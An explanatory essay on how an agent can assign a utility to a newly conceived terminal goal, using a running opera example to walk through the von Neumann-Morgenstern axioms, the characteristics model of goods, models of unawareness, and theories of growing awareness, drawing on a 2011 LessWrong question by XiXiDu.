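# How an agent can assign utility to a goal it could not previously represent

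## The question and what it presupposes

Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, describes what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers the option whose probability-weighted average is higher. A utility function assigns numbers only to outcomes that the agent can describe. But people sometimes acquire the concept of something they did not know existed, such as an art form or a branch of mathematics, and come to want it for its own sake. What utility should they assign to it if nothing they wanted before determines the answer? XiXiDu, a pseudonymous writer on the rationality forum LessWrong, asked roughly this question in 2011 in *Utility Maximization and Complex Values*. The question makes sense only under a particular account of what utilities are.

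### Utility and its scale

An outcome is a way things may turn out, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. It can concern anything. *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, another LessWrong essay, argues that an agent may calculate utilities from any property of a possible future, such as how many people have ice cream cones, and not only from its own future states of mind. A lottery is an option that leads to one of several outcomes, each with a stated probability.

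Suppose Mara is choosing how to spend a free evening, and she values an evening at home at 0, reading a novel at 6 and dancing at 10. The 6 means that she is indifferent between a novel for certain and a lottery that gives her dancing with probability 0.6 and an evening at home with probability 0.4, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. It does not measure how much she enjoys novels. If the chance of dancing were 0.7, she would take the lottery, and at 0.5 she would take the novel.

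John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that such numbers exist for any agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
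- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to an equal chance of B when the rest of the lottery stays the same.

The proof derives the numbers from preferences, so dancing has a 10 because of the gambles Mara would and would not accept. One participant in *Utility Maximization and Complex Values* made this point to argue that an agent isn't out to collect utility, and that the numbers are "just a way of keeping track" of how far the agent gets what it values. Asking which number a new thing should get therefore means asking which gambles involving that thing the agent should accept. The question also presupposes that the agent's preferences already satisfy the axioms. Mara is an idealisation in this respect, since real people's preferences satisfy them roughly at best. Another participant, after telling readers that their utility functions probably weren't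 linear, added a footnote with the "usual disclaimers" about not actually having one.

The numbers 0 and 10 are arbitrary. If we double every number and add 5, home, the novel and dancing get 5, 17 and 25. The novel is still exactly as good as the same lottery, because 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 5 = 17. Multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant and adding another constant never changes a choice between lotteries, and no other kind of change guarantees this. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a change of this kind, which turns 0, 6 and 10 degrees into 32, 42.8 and 50. Ratios of differences stay the same on every such scale. The difference between home and the novel is 0.6 of the difference between home and dancing, whether computed as (6 − 0)/(10 − 0) or as (17 − 5)/(25 − 5). Once Mara has set the zero and the unit by choosing numbers for two outcomes that she doesn't rank equally, her preferences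 determine the rest.

### What Mara's function leaves out

Now a friend tells Mara about opera. Until then she had no concept of it, so she had never considered going to it or avoiding it. A utility function assigns numbers only to the outcomes in its domain, and the domain of hers contains home, the novel and dancing. Her function is therefore undefined for opera, which is different from giving opera a utility of zero.

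On Mara's scale, 0 is the value of an evening at home, so filling the gap for opera with a 0 would make her indifferent between going to the opera and staying in, and she has formed no such preference. Worse, the effect of the rule "unfamiliar things get 0" depends on the scale. If her evenings are scored 5, 17 and 25 instead, with staying in at 5 and dancing at 25, an opera at 0 is worse than staying in. She would then be indifferent between an evening at home and a lottery with an 80 percent chance of opera and a 20 percent chance of dancing (0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 0 = 5). Both scales represent the same preferences, so we can't learn her attitude to opera from a rule that makes her neutral about it on one scale and averse to it on the other.

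Before the friend spoke, Mara broke no axiom by having no view on opera, since completeness covers only lotteries over outcomes in the domain. When the friend holds out a ticket for Friday, opera becomes one of the options, and completeness requires her to rank it. The missing number is her utility for opera, *x*. If opera turns out to lie between home and dancing, then *x* = 10*p*, where *p* is the chance of dancing at which she would be indifferent between the ticket and a lottery over dancing and home. Her old preferences don't give a value for *p*.

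### Ends and means

Many new things leave no such gap. Suppose Mara cares about opera only because the evening might end with a dance. Without the dance, it is as good to her as an evening at home. If she learns that half of all opera evenings end with a dance, the ticket is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and she stays in with her novel. If seven in ten ended with a dance, the ticket would be worth 7 and she would go. In either case, she needs only a fact about the world to calculate the ticket's value from the utilities she already has. Opera here has instrumental value, because she values it as a means to the dance.

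Suppose instead that she comes to want the opera itself, the singing and the staging, whatever happens afterwards. Philosophers call this kind of value terminal. There is no longer any reason to set the opera's utility to a weighted average of the utilities of home, novel and dancing, because she would want the opera even if it led to none of them. The problem arises only for novel goals like this one: she wants it for its own sake, she previously had no concept of it, and its value does not follow from the values of her old goals.

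Terminal and instrumental values are easier to distinguish in theory than in one's own mind. A participant in the LessWrong discussion, describing life with a single dominant goal, reported that the two feel much alike from the inside. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if a better means turned up. *Complexity of Value*, an explanatory page on the same forum, applies this test to freedom and happiness. An agent that wants only happiness and has little power may well give people a little more freedom, because that makes them a little happier. With enough power, it would instead fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness, because it valued freedom only as a means. Mara can ask herself whether she would still want Friday's ticket if the dance hall opened its doors on the same night.

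### The question on LessWrong

GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, lists XiXiDu as the author of *Utility Maximization and Complex Values* and dates it 19 June 2011. The day before, another user had started a long thread called "Why No Wireheading?" Wireheading means producing pleasure directly in the brain, without the achievements or experiences that normally cause it. XiXiDu explained in the comments that thinking about wireheading had prompted the post. XiXiDu rejected wireheading but was unsure what justified rejecting it. XiXiDu reasoned that a consistent agent needs some way to judge whether a new goal outweighs its previous ones, and it was not clear where that judgement could come from.

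One example is a stone-age hunter-gatherer who learns about opera and must fit it into his utility function, although he cannot define it in terms of anything he wanted before. Elsewhere in the exchange, the same man learns category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Category theory is the harder case because he would need years of study before he had anything to react to, whereas he could react to an opera the first time he sat through one. XiXiDu returned to the hunter-gatherer in late 2011 in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which LessWrong's *2011 Articles* credits to the same pseudonym. That post contrasts the hunter-gatherer with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, might end up with every cell off.

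### The dilemma

XiXiDu's argument is scattered over several comments. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. An agent with a consistent utility function must know how to give a number to any new goal it meets.
2. Either some measurable quantity settles that number or nothing of the kind does.
3. If nothing does, the agent must choose the number arbitrarily or by naive introspection, and this seems no better than having no utility function.
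4. If a measurable quantity does settle it, then to maximise utility is to maximise that quantity.
5. Whatever produces the quantity most effectively will then crowd out everything else the agent cares about.

So the agent is either inconsistent about new goals or left with one value where it used to have many.

The opening requirement resembles completeness but is stronger. Completeness requires Mara to have a ranking once the ticket is on offer, but it doesn't require her to have a method for arriving at one, which is what XiXiDu was asking for.

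XiXiDu called an agent without a physical unit "inconsistent", though the complaint in the comments is mostly that such an agent is unconstrained. XiXiDu argued that if people may assign utility as they like, someone could give overwhelming utility to futures in which humanity survives the arrival of superhuman AI without anyone having made an effort, and could then do nothing with a clear conscience. One could also no longer call it stupid to play the lottery. This is a real worry about what utility theory can tell people to do, but it does not show that assigning an arbitrary number to opera would break any of the four axioms.

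Choosing a unit solves the puzzle about opera. Suppose the unit is pleasant bodily sensation, and opera gives Mara eight tenths of the sensation that dancing does, counting from an evening at home. Then *x* = 8. But a device that gave her a hundred times as much as dancing would be worth 1,000, and she ought to give up opera, dancing and novels and plug herself in. She ought to stop caring about other people too, since, as XiXiDu observed, her good feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of people she helps. XiXiDu also tried a more generous unit, the number of conscious beings whose lives are worth living, and again one thing outweighed everything else, this time saving people. On LessWrong this counted as a serious drawback. The forum calls values "complex" when they do not reduce to one another, and *Fake Utility Functions* makes fun of people who think they have discovered the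 "One Great Moral Principle" from which all other values follow.

Several participants replied that maximisation by itself does no such damage. One gave the example of a person who values pleasure, kittens and mathematical knowledge at 100, 50 and 25 per unit, and adds the values up. If a unit of pleasure costs $10, a kitten $1 and a unit of mathematics $20, a dollar buys 10 units of utility as pleasure, 50 as kittens and 1.25 as mathematics. Because the values are added, the person buys only kittens, for ever. If utility is instead a product, pleasure³ × kittens² × mathematics, someone with 100 kittens and 2 units of mathematics gains about 2 percent from another kitten and 50 percent from another unit of mathematics. Utility doesn't have to be a product either. A function that gives 1 to having paper-clips and staples together, and 0 to having plenty of either without the other, is also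 a valid utility function.

This answers part of XiXiDu's worry. An agent can maximise utility and keep many values if its utility function can take any shape. Requiring a single physical unit removes that freedom, because twice as much of the unit must then be twice as good. The other part of the worry remains, because a formula that combines pleasure, kittens and mathematics has no term for opera, however cleverly it combines them. Someone who hears of opera for the first time is in the same position as Mara when her friend produced the ticket.

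There are at least five possible answers. One participant in the thread argued that the hunter-gatherer's utility function already assigns a value to opera, but he doesn't know it yet. He might estimate the value by imagining an evening at the opera and comparing it with evenings he knows. He might choose any value he likes, on the view that no choice would be a mistake. If he accepts a physical unit, he can base the value on a measurable quantity, such as pleasure, neural activity or the number of good lives. Or he may have to learn to value opera by going to it and practising how to listen, so that his later self has a value for it that his earlier self could not have worked out.

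## When a goal counts as new

Mara can work out the value of some new things from the things she already wants. We can test whether this is true of a particular new thing by imagining a second person, Nadia, who ranks every lottery over the old outcomes exactly as Mara does and agrees with her about what the new thing is and what it would lead to. If they could still disagree about how good it is, its value doesn't follow from the values of their old goals.

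### Four kinds of newness

A new thing can relate to old goals in four ways:

- It can be a new means to an old end, like the opera evening that Mara wanted only for the dance afterwards.
- It can be a new instance of a known kind, like a second opera for someone who has seen one.
- It can be a new combination of known features, like a fusion dish with familiar ingredients.
- It can be a new end, which the agent wants for its own sake and for something that none of the old goals offers.

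Mara and Nadia can't disagree about a means once they agree about what it leads to. But a means can look like an end when it takes up much of someone's life. Suppose XiXiDu's hunter-gatherer could feed his family by teaching category theory. He might study it for ten years and talk about little else, but if he wanted only the food, those years would be worth the value of the food minus the value of whatever he gave up to get it.

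A second opera is harder to place. Say Mara has now seen one opera, a two-hour comedy, and values it at 9. Her friend offers her a ticket to another, a five-hour tragedy. If all she cares about is that it's an opera, the second evening is also worth 9. But she and Nadia could agree about the comedy and disagree about the tragedy, because neither has ever had to decide how much she minds sitting still for five hours. So a second opera is merely another instance only if it doesn't differ from the first in some respect that matters to her. (Decision theorists speak of refinement when an agent splits an outcome such as "an evening at the opera" into finer ones, and of expansion when it adds an outcome that falls under none it recognised.)

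Mara has eaten kimchi and quesadillas, and now a restaurant offers her a fusion dish, a kimchi quesadilla. She and Nadia may agree about both foods and still disagree about the dish, just as someone can like strawberries and garlic but not like them together. The value of a combination follows from old values only if the old preferences also include a rule for combining the parts.

Opera is the contested case. People who think of it as singing plus drama will group it with the fusion dish, but those who think it offers something that no song or play has will call it a new end.

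### Describing opera and valuing it

XiXiDu complained that the hunter-gatherer can't define opera in terms of anything he wanted before. If "define" means describing opera in words he already understands, the complaint is mostly false. Opera is a story that people act out while singing their lines, and he presumably knows stories, acting and singing. But "define" could also mean deriving how much he should want opera from how much he wants other things. Then the complaint may well be true, since he can understand the description perfectly and still not know whether he would find the singing moving or ridiculous.

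Given enough time, a teacher could even describe category theory to the hunter-gatherer. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, with a rule for joining one arrow to the next. The hunter-gatherer's camps and the routes between them form a category. He can join a route from the river to the cave with one from the cave to the hill to make a route from the river to the hill, and staying put counts as a route from a camp to itself. The teacher could continue for years, explaining each new concept using only those the hunter-gatherer already had. He would eventually understand what category theory is, but he still couldn't work out from the value of camps and routes how many days of hunting a proof is worth.

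An agent can also derive the value of something it can barely describe. Mara couldn't say how a general anaesthetic works, but she can calculate what it's worth to her from how much she wants to avoid pain during an operation. A goal is therefore new in the sense that causes trouble when the agent can't derive its value.

### Goods as bundles of characteristics

Some economists have held that the derivation is nearly always possible. Kelvin Lancaster proposed in 1966 that people want goods for their characteristics, and that different goods have the same characteristics in different amounts. A meal, for example, has nutritional and aesthetic characteristics. If a new good has only old characteristics in new proportions, a consumer can value it as soon as she knows the proportions.

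Suppose Mara cares about two characteristics of an evening, story and music, and each unit of either adds 2 to her utility.

| Evening | Story | Music | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Novel | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Dancing | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Opera | 2 | 4 | 12 |

Her old preferences determine both weights. A novel has 3 units of story and a utility of 6, so a unit of story is worth 2, and the same calculation for dancing shows that a unit of music is also worth 2. Opera then gets 2 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 12. Mara should prefer Friday's ticket even to a guaranteed evening of dancing, and she should be indifferent between dancing and a lottery with a five-in-six chance of opera and a one-in-six chance of staying at home, since 12 × 5/6 = 10. If the model is right, her utility function already covered opera, and she only had to look up its characteristics.

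The 12 depends on the assumption that story and music add up, and her old preferences can't confirm it, because none of her old evenings had both. Suppose her utility also contains a third term, *c* × story × music, for the effect of having both. That term is zero for home, novel and dancing, so every value of *c* fits her old choices equally well. For opera it is 8*c*. If *c* is one half, opera is worth 16, and if *c* is −1, because she finds that singing ruins a plot, opera is worth 4 and she'd rather read. Lancaster allowed for something like this when he pointed out that a dinner party, which combines a meal with a social setting, may have characteristics that the two don't have separately.

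The problem is harder when an option has a characteristic Mara has never encountered. Perhaps opera matters because of the sound of a trained voice filling a hall without a microphone. Suppose an opera has 3 units of this characteristic and her other evenings have none. Its utility is then 12 + 3*w*, where *w* is the weight she gives to the voice. That utility is 15 if *w* is 1 and 3 if *w* is −3. Neither value changes how she ranks home, novels and dancing, or any lottery over them, so she cannot determine *w* from her old preferences.

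A defender of the characteristics model could reply that the voice is a bundle of characteristics, such as loudness and pitch, and that Mara has met all of them. This may be true, but it only helps if her liking for the voice is the sum of her likings for those characteristics. If it isn't, the voice raises the same problem as the fusion dish.

### Love of music as a skill

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed, more ambitiously, that we can explain behaviour without ever supposing that tastes change. One of their test cases was Alfred Marshall's observation that people who hear good music tend to want more of it. They argued that hearing the music makes an existing taste easier to satisfy, rather than creating a new one.

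In their model, people get no utility from concerts directly. They combine time and skill to produce something called music appreciation, and the utility function, U(*M*, *Z*), depends on the amount of appreciation *M* and on everything else they produce, *Z*. The function stays the same throughout life. Skill, which they call consumption capital, grows with education and with past listening. Nobody sells appreciation, so it has no market price, but it has a "shadow price", which is what it costs a person to produce one more unit:

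shadow price = *w*/*MP* − *A*

Here *w* is the hourly wage, *MP* is the appreciation that one more hour of listening produces, and *A* is the value of the time that today's listening will save later by making the listener more skilled.

Suppose Mara earns $20 an hour. As a beginner she gets half a unit of appreciation from an hour of opera, so a unit costs her $40 of time. If the skill she gains from it is worth $6 (*A*), the shadow price is 40 − 6 = $34. Twenty years later, an hour gives her two units, so a unit costs $10 of time. She has fewer years left to use any new skill, so *A* has fallen to $2 and the shadow price is 10 − 2 = $8. She consumes more appreciation because its price has fallen. She may spend fewer evenings at the opera, since each one yields four times as much.

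Heroin works in reverse, because each dose reduces the user's capital for producing euphoria later, which makes euphoria more expensive. If demand for euphoria isn't very sensitive to price, the user takes more and more heroin and gets less and less euphoria, again with no change in taste. One testable consequence of the model is that a tax on a habit should reduce it a good deal if the habit builds up capital, but only a little if it destroys capital.

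This helps with Mara's problem only if *M* was in the utility function from the start. Economists writing in 1977 could include it because they already knew about music. If none of Mara's old evenings produced any music appreciation, her old preferences would be compatible with any weight on it, just as they were with any weight on the trained voice. The hunter-gatherer's case is worse, because someone would have had to include "category theory appreciation" in his function thousands of years before the field existed. A theorist could treat it as part of a broader commodity, such as mental stimulation, but would then have to say how much stimulation a theorem produces compared with a good story round the fire, and the hunter-gatherer's old preferences don't settle that either. And if a theorist may add a commodity whenever somebody develops a new interest, no behaviour could count as a change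 of taste.

Stigler and Becker acknowledged that their thesis can't be proved directly. They said economists should choose between fixed and changing tastes by seeing which assumption explains more. That's a good reason for an economist to look for a hidden price before concluding that tastes have changed. But an assumption can help explain Mara's behaviour over twenty years without giving her a number to use on Friday.

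### How people value things they have never tried

People seem to build the value of a new option out of familiar parts. Neuroscientists in London invented 13 foods by combining pairs of familiar ones, including tea-jelly, beetroot custard and a raspberry and avocado smoothie. Nineteen volunteers who had never tasted the combinations chose between pairs of them in a brain scanner, knowing that they would have to eat one of their choices afterwards. In a separate task, they imagined the foods one after another. Nerve cells that have just responded to something respond less when it comes up again, so the researchers could test whether imagining tea-jelly uses some of the same cells as imagining tea. It apparently does, because the response to tea-jelly was weaker after tea than after an unrelated food such as avocado. This happened both in the medial prefrontal cortex, which is active when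 people evaluate options, and in the hippocampus, which is important for memory.

The effect was clear only in the first of three scanning sessions. It was also weaker in a second group of 19 people who had tasted each combination once beforehand, although in the prefrontal cortex this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. This is probably because people work out a value from the ingredients the first few times and then remember the result.

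How they combine the ingredients is less clear, but they probably don't simply add up the value of each one. *Chimpanzees Predict the Hedonic Outcome of Novel Taste Combinations* compared how apes and people chose between mixes they had not tasted before. The people often avoided the mix containing their least favourite ingredient, even when the two mixes should have been about equally good. The samples were small, and the researchers thought the participants might just have overestimated how bad the disliked ingredient would taste.

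The closest thing to a test of Mara's weighted sum comes from a study of paintings. Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration*, had seven people rate 1,001 paintings each on a four-point scale, and 1,359 people online rate about 60 each. They then modelled each person's liking for a painting as a weighted sum of 13 features. Software measured nine of these from the image, such as the contrast between hues and the size of the largest segment. Thirteen people with experience of art supplied the other four by judging whether paintings were abstract or concrete, still or dynamic, hot or cold, and positive or negative in emotional tone. A painting's features were the same for everyone, so only the weights could vary from person to person.

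Iigaya and colleagues set the model's weights using ratings of some paintings, and the model then predicted ratings of others. More surprisingly, weights set using one group of people also predicted the ratings of someone outside the group. Mara could therefore get a rough value for an unfamiliar painting from other people's weights, without consulting her own preferences.

A prediction from such a combination of features would be very rough. Vessel, Pasqualette and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Relevance Predicts the Aesthetic Appeal of Real and Synthetic Artworks*, estimate that it can predict about 20 percent of the variance in art ratings, a correlation of about 0.45 between predicted and actual ratings. A neural network trained for the purpose predicted 16.4 percent. Better features would not help much, because people agree so little about art. Shared taste accounts for only 10 to 20 percent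 of the reliable variance, and the rest differs from person to person. If the features get the same weights for everyone, no list of a painting's own properties can predict more than the shared part.

Part of this remainder depends on what people already care about, so it need not mean that art involves something underivable. Vessel and colleagues found, first with 33 participants and then with 208 online, that people liked artworks more when they rated them as relevant to themselves. They then made pictures for 45 people by applying the styles of existing artworks to photographs that matched each person's memories, interests and identity. The participants liked these better than comparable pictures without that personal connection, and about as much as works by human artists. John O'Doherty, who worked on the painting model, suggested in Caltech's *Computers Predict People's Tastes in Art*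 that the unexplained part may have to do with a painting's meaning and the viewer's past experiences. He thought a model might capture these too, but only after a detailed study of each individual.

A more serious obstacle to using such weights for opera is that weights someone has for one kind of thing may be wrong for another. *Item Features Interact With Item Category in Their Influence on Preferences* tested the same visual features on fractal images, faces and snacks. Participants preferred fractals with higher hue values but showed no such preference for faces or snacks, and they preferred more saturated colours in faces but not in fractals or snacks. So we can't assume that music has the same weight for someone at an opera as in a dance hall. Weights can transfer between more similar things. In *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content*,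 models of how beautiful viewers found one film from moment to moment also predicted their ratings of another, although predictions from one viewer to another were weaker for *Loving Vincent*, the more artistic of the two films.

The participants in these experiments already knew what paintings, films and food were. The painting studies concern new instances of a known kind, and the food studies concern new combinations. None of the studies shows people coming to like a kind of thing they previously had no concept of, so the experiments give no direct evidence about new ends.

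### Unawareness and uncertainty

Before her friend mentioned opera, Mara couldn't have wondered whether the theatre would stage one on Friday. She was unaware of the possibility, not uncertain about it. In *Preference-Based Unawareness*, Schipper (2011) describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Svetlova and van Elst (2014) make the same distinction using lists in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*. An unaware agent's list of what might happen is incomplete, whereas an uncertain agent has a complete list but doesn't know which item will come true. The uncertain agent may not even know the probabilities. For example, someone with an untested coin might say only that the chance of heads is between 45 and 55 percent, but heads and tails are both on the list.

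Schipper shows that being unaware of an event differs from assigning it a probability of zero. Suppose one clause of a contract pays Mara $100 if the theatre stages an opera on Friday, and another pays her $100 if it doesn't. If she is certain there will be no opera, she ignores the first clause but cares a lot about the second. If she has no concept of opera, neither clause affects her choices. An agent is unaware of an event when neither prizes that depend on its happening nor prizes that depend on its not happening affect the agent's preferences. The test would be awkward to run on a real person, since explaining the contract to Mara would give her the concept.

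The usual models of knowledge have no room for such an agent. A standard state-space model lists all the possible states of the world, and an agent knows something if it is true in every state that the agent can't rule out. The economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998 that no model of this type can represent unawareness, given three modest requirements:

1. If Mara is unaware of something, she doesn't know it, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
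2. If she is unaware of opera, she is also unaware of being unaware of opera.
3. She never knows that she is unaware of opera in particular. (She may still suspect that there are art forms she has never heard of.)

Suppose Mara is unaware of opera. By the third requirement, the statement "Mara doesn't know that she is unaware of opera" is true in every state. In a standard model an agent knows whatever is true in every state, so Mara knows this statement. But by the second requirement, she is unaware that she is unaware of opera. The first requirement then implies that she can't know the statement. This contradiction means that in a standard model Mara is never unaware of anything.

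The models Schipper uses avoid the contradiction by having several sets of states, some with a richer vocabulary than others. In the sets with a poorer vocabulary, "there is an opera on Friday" is neither true nor false, because the states don't contain the concept. The statement about Mara's knowledge is no longer true in every state, so the proof fails. When she learns about opera, she moves to a set of states with a richer vocabulary.

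This explains precisely how Mara can lack a concept, but not how she should value what the concept refers to. The prizes in Schipper's model are sums of money, which the agent can value however few concepts it has. An investor who overlooks a liability in a share purchase agreement has missed a possible event, but still knows what it is to lose money. Mara's new outcome is an evening at the opera, and she has not been given a value for it.

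## What consistency requires when an outcome is added

Mara now has the concept of opera and a ticket to accept or refuse, so her utility function has to cover four outcomes instead of three. Suppose she wants to keep her old preferences, so that a novel is still exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of dancing and a 0.4 chance of an evening at home. A utility function that covers all four outcomes and preserves her old preferences is an extension of her old one. There are infinitely many extensions, one for each number she could give to opera, and the four axioms allow all of them. But once she judges that opera is exactly as good as some lottery over the other three outcomes, only one extension is left.

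### One free number

The proof has three steps.

1. *The old numbers can stay.* Mara still ranks lotteries over home, novel and dancing as she did before, so any utility function for her new preferences also has to represent the old ones. Functions that represent the same preferences differ only in their zero and unit. She can therefore choose the scale on which home is still 0 and dancing is still 10, and on that scale the novel is still 6.
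2. *Any number will do for opera.* Pick any real number *x*, and let Mara always prefer the lottery with the higher average. Her preferences are complete and transitive because averages are numbers, and numbers always come in an order. Continuity holds because, as she shifts probability from a better lottery to a worse one, the average passes through every value in between. Independence holds because adding the same remainder to two lotteries adds the same amount to both averages. Her old preferences survive too, since a lottery with no chance of opera multiplies *x* by zero.
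3. *Different numbers give different preferences.* Say Mara gives opera a 7 and Nadia gives it a 20. Offer each of them a choice between a 75 percent chance of dancing (otherwise home) and a 20 percent chance of opera (otherwise a novel). The gamble on dancing is worth 7.5 to both women. The gamble on opera is worth 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.2 to Mara and 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 6 = 8.8 to Nadia, so Mara takes the dancing and Nadia takes the opera. We can construct such a choice for any two numbers, because a small enough chance of opera brings both values into the range between 0 and 10, where some gamble on dancing lies between them.

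The proof assumes that Mara already preferred some of the old outcomes to others. If home, novel and dancing were all the same to her, they would all get 0, and giving opera 3 would represent the same preferences as giving it 300, since multiplying every number by 100 turns one into the other. She could then only decide whether opera was better than the other three, worse or just as good.

The proof also requires utilities to be real numbers, so opera's utility can't be infinite. Suppose Mara would give up a guaranteed evening of dancing for a one-in-a-million chance of opera and an evening at home otherwise. This preference is extreme, but a finite utility above 10 million can represent it. If she would do the same for any chance of opera, however small, no real number is large enough, and her preferences violate continuity.

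### Fixing the number with one comparison

To find *x*, Mara needs one lottery that makes her indifferent. The right lottery depends on whether she ranks opera below home, above dancing or between the two.

| Mara is indifferent between | Equation | Utility of opera |
|---|---|---|
| Opera, and a 0.7 chance of dancing (otherwise home) | *x* = 0.7 × 10 | 7 |
| Dancing, and a 0.5 chance of opera (otherwise home) | 10 = 0.5*x* | 20 |
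| Home, and a 0.2 chance of dancing (otherwise opera) | 0 = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8*x* | −2.5 |

An ordinary choice gives her less information than this. If she picks the ticket over a novel, she learns only that *x* is more than 6. That may be all she needs on Friday, when the novel is the only alternative.

The axioms can show that Mara's first answer conflicts with her second, but not that the first is wrong. Suppose she says that opera is as good as a 0.7 chance of dancing, and later says that a novel is as good as a 0.5 chance of opera, with home otherwise both times. Her first answer implies that *x* is 7, and her second implies that 0.5*x* = 6, so *x* is 12. She can't keep both answers and satisfy the axioms, and someone could exploit the conflict with a money pump, a series of trades that she accepts one at a time and that leaves her with what she started with but less money. The axioms don't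 determine which answer she should give up.

If Mara settles on 7 for opera, she has also settled every other gamble that involves opera, including ones she has never thought about. For instance, she has to be indifferent between a novel and a six-in-seven chance of the ticket with home otherwise. XiXiDu's complaint that an agent without a physical unit can assign utility however it likes is therefore true only of the first comparison.

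### When opera comes with other things

So far, an evening at the opera has been an alternative to some other evening. But many goods can be had together, and then it's no longer clear what "the utility of opera" refers to.

Suppose Mara is choosing memberships for next year and knows of three: the library, the dance hall and the swimming pool. She can take or leave each one, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 bundles, from no memberships to all three. Each bundle is an outcome with its own utility. When the opera house starts offering membership, she can add it to any of the 8 bundles, which creates 8 new outcomes. She has to assign a utility to each new outcome, and her old preferences don't determine any of them.

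The axioms don't require opera to add the same amount to every bundle, though most people would assume it does and so expect to need only one number. Say the library is worth 6 to Mara, the dance hall 10 and the pool 4, and these values add up. If opera adds 7 to whatever she has, opera alone is worth 7, opera with the dance hall 17 and all four memberships 27. But opera might add 7 on its own, only 2 if she already dances every Friday, and 9 if she has a library card and likes to read the story beforehand.

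A weaker assumption leaves two free numbers. Suppose that having the opera membership would never change Mara's choices between lotteries over the other three. Her utilities for bundles with opera must then represent the same preferences over those lotteries as her utilities for bundles without it, so the two sets of utilities can differ only in zero and unit:

utility with opera = *a* × utility without opera + *k*

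Here *k* is the value of opera on its own, since the utility of having no memberships is 0. The positive number *a* measures how much opera affects the value of everything else. Additivity is the special case in which *a* is 1.

Mara can find out whether she is such a case by comparing two coin tosses. The first gives her both opera and the dance hall on heads and neither on tails. The second gives her only opera on heads and only the dance hall on tails. Both tosses give her an even chance of each membership, so if her values add up, she will value the tosses equally. But suppose *k* is 7 and *a* is one half, perhaps because opera leaves her with half as much energy for anything else. Opera with the dance hall is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 7 = 12. The first toss is worth 6 and the second is worth 8.5, so she prefers the second, which guarantees her exactly one membership.

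### Splitting an outcome she already recognised

So far, learning about opera has been an expansion, because it added a new outcome to Mara's list. Suppose instead that she has always known about the town's concert hall and valued an evening there at 6 without asking what was on. Now she learns that some of these evenings are operas and the rest are familiar concerts, which she values at 5. This is a refinement, because it splits an outcome she already had.

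Mara now seems able to calculate the value of opera, *x*. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that when something can happen in several ways, its value is the average of the values of those ways, weighted by how likely each is if the thing happens. If a quarter of the evenings are operas and Mara keeps the 6, then 0.25*x* + 0.75 × 5 = 6, so *x* is 9. If only one evening in twenty is an opera, then 0.05*x* + 0.95 × 5 = 6, and *x* is 25. In general, *x* = 5 + 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of opera, so if one evening in a hundred is an opera, *x* has to be 105.

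Oddly, opera is worth more the less often the hall puts it on, because it has to account for the whole difference between 6 and 5 however rarely it appears. The rarer it is, the more a small error in the old number changes its value, and hardly anyone knows the value of an evening out precisely enough to avoid such errors. If Mara should have valued the hall at 5.5, opera that appears one night in twenty is worth 15 rather than 25. If she should have valued the hall at 4.5, it's worth −5.

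Mara may not know *p* either. In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2021) proposed a rule for updating beliefs when someone becomes aware of new possibilities and learns something about them at the same time. In his main example, a patient learns that a disease he knew about has two variants. The rule constrains the total probability of the two variants but not how the patient divides it between them. If Mara follows the same rule, she is free to choose *p*, and the old 6 gives her at most the equation *p*(*x* − 5) = 1, which has a solution for *p* whenever *x* is at least 6.

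Whether Mara should keep the 6 depends on where it came from. Suppose she had been to the hall forty times, and ten of those evenings were operas that she enjoyed without knowing what to call them. The 6 then reflects some experience of opera, and 9 is a sensible estimate. If she had never been and was guessing from a poster, the 6 contains no information about opera. If she valued the hall at more than a concert because she hoped for something she couldn't yet describe (decision theorists call this placeholder a catch-all outcome), the 6 reflects how good she expected the unknown thing to be, which may have little to do with how good opera is.

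Jeffrey's averaging rule isn't one of the four axioms, and there's serious reason to doubt that it applies when awareness changes. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, reserves it for a "classical" agent. If being rich could mean being moderately rich or very rich, such an agent values being rich at the average of the two, even while it can't tell them apart. Dietrich finds it hard to imagine how someone could weigh up possibilities that they aren't aware of. His own theory requires only that an agent keeps the utilities of outcomes it recognises both before and after the change, apart from a possible change of zero and unit. Home, novel and dancing are still on Mara's list, so their numbers stay. "An evening at the hall" has been replaced by two finer outcomes, whose average doesn't have to be 6. She can decide what opera is worth to her and then recalculate the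 value of the hall.

### Karni and Vierø's theory of growing awareness

The lotteries above have stated chances. In life Mara also has to judge how likely things are, and a discovery can change those judgments. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010; journal version 2013), the economists Karni and Vierø worked out what happens to an agent's beliefs and utilities together when it discovers a new consequence (their word for an outcome). One of their examples is Columbus, who presumably considered sinking, turning back and reaching India, but could not have considered finding a new continent.

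In their theory an agent begins with a list of things it can do and a list of consequences. A state of the world specifies which consequence each action would have. Say Mara has invitations from Ana and Ben for Friday, and each might turn out to mean dancing or an evening with a novel. There are 2 × 2 = 4 states. Once she knows about opera, each invitation might also turn out to mean opera, so there are 3 × 3 = 9. (A third invitation would work differently. It would split each of the 4 old states in two, because every state would also have to specify where that invitation led.)

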